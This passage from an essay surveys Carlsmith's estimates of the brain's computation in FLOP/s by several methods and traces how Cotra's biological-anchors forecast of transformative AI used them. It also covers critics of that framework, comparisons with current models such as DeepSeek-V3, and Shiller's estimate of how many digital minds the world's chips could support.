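Because the functional method scales up from an artificial system, it avoids the question of which biological details matter. Moravec used the retina, the thin layer of tissue at the back of the eye that processes images before sending them down the optic nerve. In his experience with robot vision, detecting an edge or a movement in one patch of an image took about 100 calculations. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and he assumed that each needed ten such detections per second:

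10^6 fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10^9 calculations per second

The brain has roughly 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and up to a million times as many synapses, and comparisons by mass, volume or energy use fall in between. Scaling up the retina's computation by these ratios gives a whole-brain figure of 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second. Moravec preferred mass and volume, which gave him 10^14, while Sandberg preferred neuron count.

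The retina does more than Moravec allowed for. It anticipates motion, adapts to different levels of light and signals when an expected flash fails to appear. Newer models predict the spikes that the retina's ganglion cells send to the brain. The predictions of a 2019 network trained on salamander retinas had a correlation above 0.7 with the real responses. For comparison, a cell's responses to repeats of the same image correlate at about 0.8. A 2017 network captured about 80% of the explainable variance in primate cells. Carlsmith estimates that the two networks use about 10^7 and 10^8 FLOP/s per ganglion cell, or 10^13 and 10^14 for the whole retina. Scaling these figures up in the same way as Moravec's gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain.

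These numbers depend heavily on how many cells share one network. The salamander network needs about 2×10^10 FLOP/s even for a single cell, but adding more cells requires little extra computation. Carlsmith divided the total among 2,500 cells. Had he used the 5 to 15 cells of a typical experiment, the figure per cell would have been about 200 times higher. For the primate network he assumed one cell per network, which may greatly overstate the computation needed per cell. He also notes that image classifiers with much larger inputs use a similar amount of computation, even though they probably do some of the retina's work and much else. He therefore regards the higher retina figures as weak evidence. The retina may also be a poor guide to the rest of the brain, since it learns less and its signals flow mostly in one direction.

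His other functional estimate starts from EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier that uses about 10^9 FLOP per image. The right label is among its top five predictions 95% of the time, which is roughly human performance on that test. People can recognise about ten images a second, so the classifier would need 10^10 FLOP/s to match that rate. To scale this up to the whole brain, Carlsmith had to guess how much of the visual cortex's capacity goes into this kind of classification, and how much bigger the network would have to be to match people fully. He took the visual cortex to contain 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, and V1, its first stage, 0.3 to 3%.

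| Version | Share of capacity used for classification | Increase in network cost | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% of visual cortex | 10 times | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 1% of visual cortex | 100 times | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 1% of V1 | 1,000 times | 3×10^16 to 3×10^17 |

Some evidence supports comparing the two systems. Networks trained to classify images are among the best predictors of activity in the visual cortex, and both contain units that respond to edges and curves. But the visual cortex does more than classify images. In one study of V1 in monkeys, the image explained more than 15% of the variance in firing in only about half of the 307 neurons. In mice, V1 also responds to the animal's own movements. Carlsmith worries that asking what share of the visual cortex a classifier replaces may be like asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow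 replaces. He says he pulled the factor of 1,000 "out of thin air". An object detector, which also has to locate the things it identifies, can use 300 times as much computation per image as this classifier.

Carlsmith still takes the result as weak evidence that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is not far too low. To get well above 10^17, one would have to assume that the classifier uses about a thousandth of the FLOP/s needed to do what just 1% of V1 does.

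### The limit method

The limit method starts from Landauer's principle, a result in physics about the energy cost of erasing information. Erasing a bit takes a memory that could have been in either of two states and leaves it in one. This lowers the memory's entropy, and because total entropy cannot fall, the surroundings have to absorb at least as much, as heat. The minimum energy is *kT* ln 2 per bit, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this is 3×10^-21 joules. A brain running on 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, can therefore erase at most:

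20 ÷ (3×10^-21) ≈ 7×10^21 bits per second

An ordinary FLOP also erases bits, since it turns two numbers into one. With 8-bit numbers it erases at least 8 bits, so a computer using as much power as the brain could perform at most about 10^21 FLOP/s. Multiplier circuits in current chips also erase bits at intermediate steps, about 500 bits for an 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the maximum to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

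But these are limits on a computer that performs FLOPs, and the brain may work differently. In principle, a machine can carry out any computation while erasing very little, as long as it keeps enough information to run each step backwards. If the brain did this, a conventional computer could need more than one FLOP for every bit the brain erased to do the same work. An upper bound therefore requires assuming that each useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce it.

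The experts Carlsmith consulted disagreed about this assumption. The physicists Jared Kaplan and Jess Riedel thought it probably holds. Riedel argued that perception necessarily throws information away, because the brain has to reduce the trillions of photons that hit the eye to a decision such as which way to dodge a rock. Christiano replied that if evolution had found useful ways to compute without erasing bits, brains might have relied on them from the start. Michael Frank, who works on computers that avoid erasing bits, thought it possible that some processes in the brain come close to computing this way.

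Carlsmith is more impressed by how much energy the brain's known mechanisms use. A single spike in the cortex dissipates 10^10 to 10^11 *kT*. Even one molecule of ATP, which cells use as fuel, releases about 25 *kT*, and the brain can use at most about 2×10^20 ATP molecules per second. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten of these molecules to do as much useful computing as one FLOP, which would put the limit below 2×10^19 FLOP/s. Carlsmith acknowledges that this argument has little to do with Landauer's principle. It also relies on a judgement about how much useful computing the brain can do with each molecule.

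But it does give another reason to doubt the highest figure from dendrites. The brain's supply of ATP comes to about 2×10^9 molecules per second for each of its 10^11 neurons. If every neuron did the equivalent of 2×10^10 FLOP/s, each molecule would have to power the equivalent of ten FLOPs, a hundred times more than Christiano thought possible.

### The communication method

AI Impacts estimated the brain's computing power from the rate at which it moves information. They used traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure designed for supercomputers of how fast a machine can search a large random network by following the links between its points. They treated neurons as the points and synapses as the links, and counted each spike through a synapse as one traversal. This gives the brain about 2×10^13 to 6×10^14 TEPS. Eight leading supercomputers performed about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS.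 At the same ratio, the brain would perform about 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s.

This isn't an independent check on the mechanistic method, because it starts from the same count of spikes through synapses. It adds only the ratio, which in effect assigns 500 to 600 FLOP to each spike because engineers designed eight machines with that balance.

Christiano suggested a different comparison, based on how fast the brain and a V100 move data. By his rough estimate, neurons move about 10^11 bytes per second over short distances and 10^9 across the brain, while a V100 moves 10^12 within the chip and 3×10^11 to and from other chips. If evolution and chip designers are about equally good at balancing communication against computation, the brain should perform no more than the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s. But a similar argument based on memory suggests a higher figure. If each synapse stores about one byte, it would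 take roughly 3,000 to 30,000 V100s to store that much. Carlsmith did not check the estimates behind the communication method and puts little weight on it.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Basis | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Spikes through synapses and simple neuron models | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Mechanistic, very high | Beniaguev's seven-layer network for every neuron | 2×10^21 |
| Functional | Moravec's retina estimate | 10^12 to 10^15 |
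| Functional | Neural-network models of the retina | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Functional | Image classifier compared with visual cortex | 10^13 to 3×10^17 |
| Limit | Erasing bits on 20 watts | At most 10^19 to 7×10^21 |
| Communication | Ratio of FLOP/s to TEPS in supercomputers | 10^16 to 3×10^17 |
| Communication | Comparison with a V100 | At most 10^14 |

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He puts the probability that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required at under 10%. He reached these personal judgements by weighing the arguments and the experts' opinions, without using a formula to combine the rows of the table.

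He gives a fuller set of probabilities only for the narrower question of the minimum FLOP/s needed by a brain-like model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the same role as in the brain. He puts about 15% on less than 10^13, 30% on 10^13 to 10^15, 30% on 10^15 to 10^17, 20% on 10^17 to 10^21, and 5% on more than 10^21. So even for this kind of model, he thinks there is about a one in four chance that his main range is too low. He also finds it very plausible that a model wouldn't need to include every neuron and synapse, in which case it could run on fewer FLOP/s.

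## How the estimate entered forecasts of transformative AI

Carlsmith estimated how much computation it takes to run a human-level system. A forecaster also needs to know how much it takes to train one, and when somebody could pay for it. Cotra (2020) tried to estimate both in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. By TAI, or transformative AI, she roughly means AI that could raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. Her report is a draft, and she described its numbers as "very much in flux" when she announced it in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020).

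### From the brain to a training run

Cotra starts from a central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. She assumes a transformative model would need about ten times as much, 10^16 FLOP/s, because the AI designs of 2020 seemed less efficient than brains. Part of her evidence was Christiano's brief comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts, in which the human versions typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy. In a comment that Scott Alexander reported in *Open Thread 422* (2026), David Schneider-Joseph objected that comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys are little evidence about AI, because they would have produced much the same result 20 years earlier or later, however good the algorithms were at the time.

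The next step is to estimate the training compute:

Training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per data point × number of data points

The first term is the 10^16 FLOP/s. The number of data points depends on how many parameters, or adjustable numbers set by training, the model has. Cotra assumed about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, partly because of Carlsmith's work: if a synapse receives 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, a model might use each parameter about that often. A model running on 10^16 FLOP/s would then have about 3×10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. She estimated the number of data points by extrapolating from existing networks, in which the data required grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.8.

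The middle term, which Cotra calls the horizon length, is how long a model has to act before it gets useful feedback on how well it did. Predicting the next word takes about a second. Learning a skill whose results appear only after months might require data points that are each months long. Cotra considered anything from one second to several years plausible, and this was her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median for the training compute ranges from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, depending on the horizon.

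These calculations cover three of her six hypotheses, or "anchors". The others start from the human genome, a human lifetime and the whole of evolution:

| Anchor | What sets the training compute | Weight | Effect of a tenfold higher brain figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation a brain does by about age 32 | 5% | 10 times |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after seconds or minutes | 20% | About 100 times |
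| Genome | Brain-sized computation, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% | 10 times |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after hours or days | 30% | About 100 times |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after months or years | 15% | About 100 times |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% | None |
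| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | 10% | None |

Anchors that together carry 80% of the weight therefore use the brain figure. The neural network anchors in effect use it twice, because a higher figure means that the model needs more computation to run and that it is larger, so it also needs more data.

The evolution anchor uses a figure for nematode worms instead of the human one. Cotra reasoned that most of our ancestors had tiny nervous systems, and took nematodes as typical. She multiplied 10^21 animals alive at a time by 10^4 FLOP/s each and by 10^16 seconds to get 10^41 FLOP. But a nematode has about 7,500 synapses, so 10^4 FLOP/s is roughly 1 FLOP per synapse per second. If estimating computation per synapse is a mistake for human brains, it may be a mistake for worms too.

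### The lifetime calculation

The lifetime anchor makes the most direct use of Carlsmith's figure. It takes about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, for a person to grow from infancy to peak productivity:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Carlsmith's mechanistic range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s would put the total between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP. Cotra did not expect AI training to be as efficient as a child's learning, so she set her median at 10^27, a thousand times higher than the central figure. OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, had learned from 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. Babies may also start with knowledge from evolution.

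She gave this anchor a weight of only 5% because it implied that companies were missing an obvious opportunity. DeepMind had already spent about 10^23 FLOP, at a cost of around $1 million, on AlphaStar, a StarCraft-playing program. If 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP were enough for transformative AI, she would have expected someone to have paid for it, or at least to have made a lot of money on the way. She therefore ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of anything between 10^23 and 10^27.

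The same argument counts against the lower end of the mechanistic range. At 10^13 FLOP/s, a lifetime of brain computation would total a tenth of the computation used to train AlphaStar. This doesn't show that 10^13 FLOP/s is too low to run a brain-like system. The argument also assumes that people in 2020 knew how to make a machine learn as efficiently as a child, and that assumption is weaker than the 10^13 figure.

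### From a training run to a date

To forecast when transformative AI would arrive, Cotra estimated how much computation a developer could afford each year and compared it with her distribution of requirements. According to *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, she assumed that spending on the largest training run would be $1 billion in 2025 and would double about every two years until it approached a cap of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She also expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, and better algorithms to lower the requirement by making each FLOP do about 1.3 times as much each year.

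Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives the results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that the forecast understates the uncertainty, because Cotra used a full distribution only for training compute and single guesses for spending, prices and algorithms.

How far does a tenfold error in the brain figure move the date? That depends on how fast the computation available for training is growing:

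| Yearly growth | Where the rate comes from | Delay if the requirement is 10 times higher | Delay if it is 100 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | Cotra's assumptions once spending has reached its cap | 4 years | 8 years |
| 2.4 times | Cotra's assumptions before the cap | 2.6 years | 5.3 years |
| 3.6 times | Epoch AI's data, computation only | 1.8 years | 3.6 years |
| 10.7 times | Epoch AI's data, including better algorithms | 1 year | 1.9 years |

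The last column applies to the neural network anchors, which have most of the weight. If the brain needs 10^17 FLOP/s instead of 10^15, these anchors require about 10,000 times as much compute. That means a delay of ten or eleven years if growth is 2.4 times a year, but only about four years if it is 10.7 times.

Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in AI, and its figures come by way of Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Alexander concludes that Cotra's worst error was in algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the actual rate was about three times. Her estimate came mainly from one study of image classifiers, a relatively easy task on which researchers had already found many of the available improvements, and she had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other. Over a decade, the difference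 between 1.3 and 3 compounds to a factor of about 4,000, which is nearly as wide as Carlsmith's whole range. (Alexander writes that she expected 3.6-fold growth overall, but her own assumptions multiply to about 2.4.)

Cotra and others revised the forecast without needing a new estimate of the brain's computational power. In August 2022 Cotra moved her overall median from about 2050 to 2040, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. In 2023 Tom Davidson updated her model to account for AI speeding up AI research and got a median of 2043. John Crox later put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model and got 2030.

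### Critics of the framework

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach. He argued that the brain's computation does not constrain how people will build AI, because engineers won't use computation the way evolution did. He also expected new methods to overtake any forecast that relied on steady improvement in old ones. Many people could build an aeroplane by 1920, though nobody could in 1900, and a trend line for the resources needed to fly would not have helped much to predict this. If today's methods would take until the 2050s, people would probably find better ones first. He therefore thought the forecast was unreliable and its predicted date too late.

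Carlsmith could accept the first part of this, since he estimated only how much computation would be enough. The dispute is over whether such a figure is useful for forecasting. Cotra thought it was, even if transformative AI arrived by a very different path, because it would probably arrive by the time one expensive path became affordable. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to lead Open Philanthropy, defended the method on similar grounds in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but valued the framework for the bounds it put on the date.

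This seems right but incomplete. A method that needs less compute would only bring the date forward, so Yudkowsky's argument only slightly weakens a claim that transformative AI will probably arrive *before* some date, but it weakens a median of 2052 much more, and people were bound to read that median as a prediction. Even the claim about a latest date depends on training being able to find the right software, and Carlsmith's figure provides no evidence about that.

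Alexander thinks the record is mixed. As Cotra assumed, AI has improved mostly through more computation and steadily better algorithms, but her date now looks about 20 years too late, and Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) gives Yudkowsky more credit. It says the kind of change he had in mind includes the systems that appeared around 2024, which use much more computation to work through a problem before answering. It also objects to averaging over anchors that have nothing to do with how AI gets built, such as the one based on worms. Alexander replies in effect that these anchors made little difference, because the model gives almost the same date with only the medium-horizon anchor. The forecast therefore relied more on the brain figure than the list of six anchors suggests.

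Other critics thought Cotra's requirements were too low. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest for arguments about AI, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) put the brain at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. They multiplied the probabilities of ten steps they considered necessary for AI to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043, and got 0.4%. They gave the lowest probability, 16%, to bringing the cost of running such a system below $25 an hour. They estimated that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains and would improve by at most 100 times within 15 years.

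Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's lower figure is a thousand times higher than 10^17, the top of the range Carlsmith finds plausible from the mechanistic method. It does fall between the two numbers in his overall judgement, 10^15 and 10^21, but he thinks 10^15 is probably enough, so those numbers are not the ends of a range. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were very unsure how much computation AI would need, and gave an 80% chance that the amount would be within four orders of magnitude of the brain's, in either direction.

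### Comparison with present AI systems

AI companies have now trained models with far more than 10^24 FLOP. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* cites Epoch AI's estimates of about 2×10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 5×10^25 for GPT-5 and more than 10^26 for GPT-4.5. These figures come from a chatbot's summary, and OpenAI hasn't published its own, so they are reliable only to an order of magnitude. The largest is about 100 times the lifetime total and equal to the total implied by the top of Carlsmith's range.

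Cotra's requirements assume the algorithms of 2020, so a comparison has to account for later improvements. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a training run of 10^26 FLOP in early 2025 was equivalent to one of more than 10^28 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is above her median for the lifetime anchor and well below 10^31, the lowest of her medians for the neural network anchors. The world economy has not started growing at 30% a year, which counts against the lifetime anchor, though not decisively, since businesses may take years to make full use of a system that is already capable enough.

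The models themselves are much smaller than Cotra expected a transformative model to be. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024 with its weights and size, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. At 2 FLOP per active parameter and 100 tokens a second, that comes to about 7×10^12 FLOP/s. A model with 10^11 active parameters would need:

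2 FLOP × 10^11 parameters × 100 tokens per second = 2×10^13 FLOP/s

This is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range, and 100 tokens a second is far faster than anyone reads or speaks. At five tokens a second, closer to human speed, the same model would need 10^12 FLOP/s, a thousandth of Cotra's figure for the brain.

Cotra wrote that the lifetime anchor could be right if, for example, a model ran on only 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP for each second of human-speed work, had a similar number of parameters, and could learn from data points a few seconds long. She thought the small size quite unlikely. Current language models fit this description fairly well, since most of their training consists of predicting the next token. They are not transformative in her sense, but they can do a good deal more than she expected from models of that size. In 2020 she wrote that her framework implied the models of the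 time should be less capable than mice.

Carlsmith's three example tasks allow a more specific comparison. The first is to solve a complex software problem within an hour. In February 2026, Alexander cited measurements by the evaluation group METR as evidence that AI systems could handle tasks that take people hours and were close to handling tasks that take a full day. By late 2026, AI systems often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

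The Putnam task requires a perfect score on new problems in six hours. In 2025 DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2, which is about the same size as V3, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 competition. DeepSeek got this score by running many attempts and checks, which takes far more computation than producing one stream of text. AI systems have since proved theorems much harder than any Putnam problem.

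How well a system reviews a paper for *Nature* is harder to judge, because there is no answer key and referees often disagree. Carlsmith chose this task before he saw GPT-3's results. He then added in a note that people might debate whether GPT-3 could already do it, depending on their opinion of peer review.

To compare these systems with Carlsmith's estimate, we need to count all the computation they use within the time allowed. In an hour, a computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs 3.6×10^18 FLOP, enough for a model with 10^11 active parameters to process about 18 million tokens, ignoring the extra computation that long texts require. At 10^13 FLOP/s, the model could process about 180,000. If it solves the software problem within one of these token limits, the corresponding FLOP/s is enough for that task. That result would be direct evidence on Carlsmith's question and wouldn't depend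 on any theory of how neurons work.

A computer program's success at a task is evidence about that one task. Carlsmith's number has to be enough for every cognitive task a brain can do, so the hardest task for a computer matters most, and success at programming is weak evidence of how much computation it takes to learn a new job over several months. A program's success also doesn't show how much computation the brain itself performs. An efficient program might do in 10^13 FLOP/s what the brain does less directly, or the brain might use most of its capacity for things the program doesn't do, such as controlling a body.

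Counting only the computation needed to run a model also leaves out the computation used to train it. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3×10^24 FLOP, or three times Cotra's estimate of the computation a brain performs in a lifetime. A model can need little computation to run partly because its developer already used computation to find good parameters. The same is true of a person if evolution and childhood count as training.

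Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figure fits worst in this comparison. A model running at 2×10^13 FLOP/s uses one five-millionth of their lower estimate for the brain, and falls below even the wide range to which they gave 80% probability. They could still be right about work that current systems can't do, but software engineering no longer seems to need 10^20 FLOP/s.

### A unit for counting digital minds

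Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s has also been used outside forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, which Derek Shiller published in January 2026, uses it as a unit to calculate how many digital minds the world's chips could support. Shiller counts an AI system as a digital mind if it has enough traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and general intelligence, without claiming that it is conscious.

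Shiller estimates the number of digital minds in two ways, from the products people might want, such as virtual friends, assistants and game characters, and from the likely supply of computation. Together the estimates suggest that there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s affects only the supply estimate. The same chips would support a hundredth as many minds if each needed 10^17 FLOP/s, and 100 times as many if each needed 10^13. Shiller expects demand to limit the number of minds more than supply does. If so, a lower figure would change little, but a much higher one could make computation the main limit.
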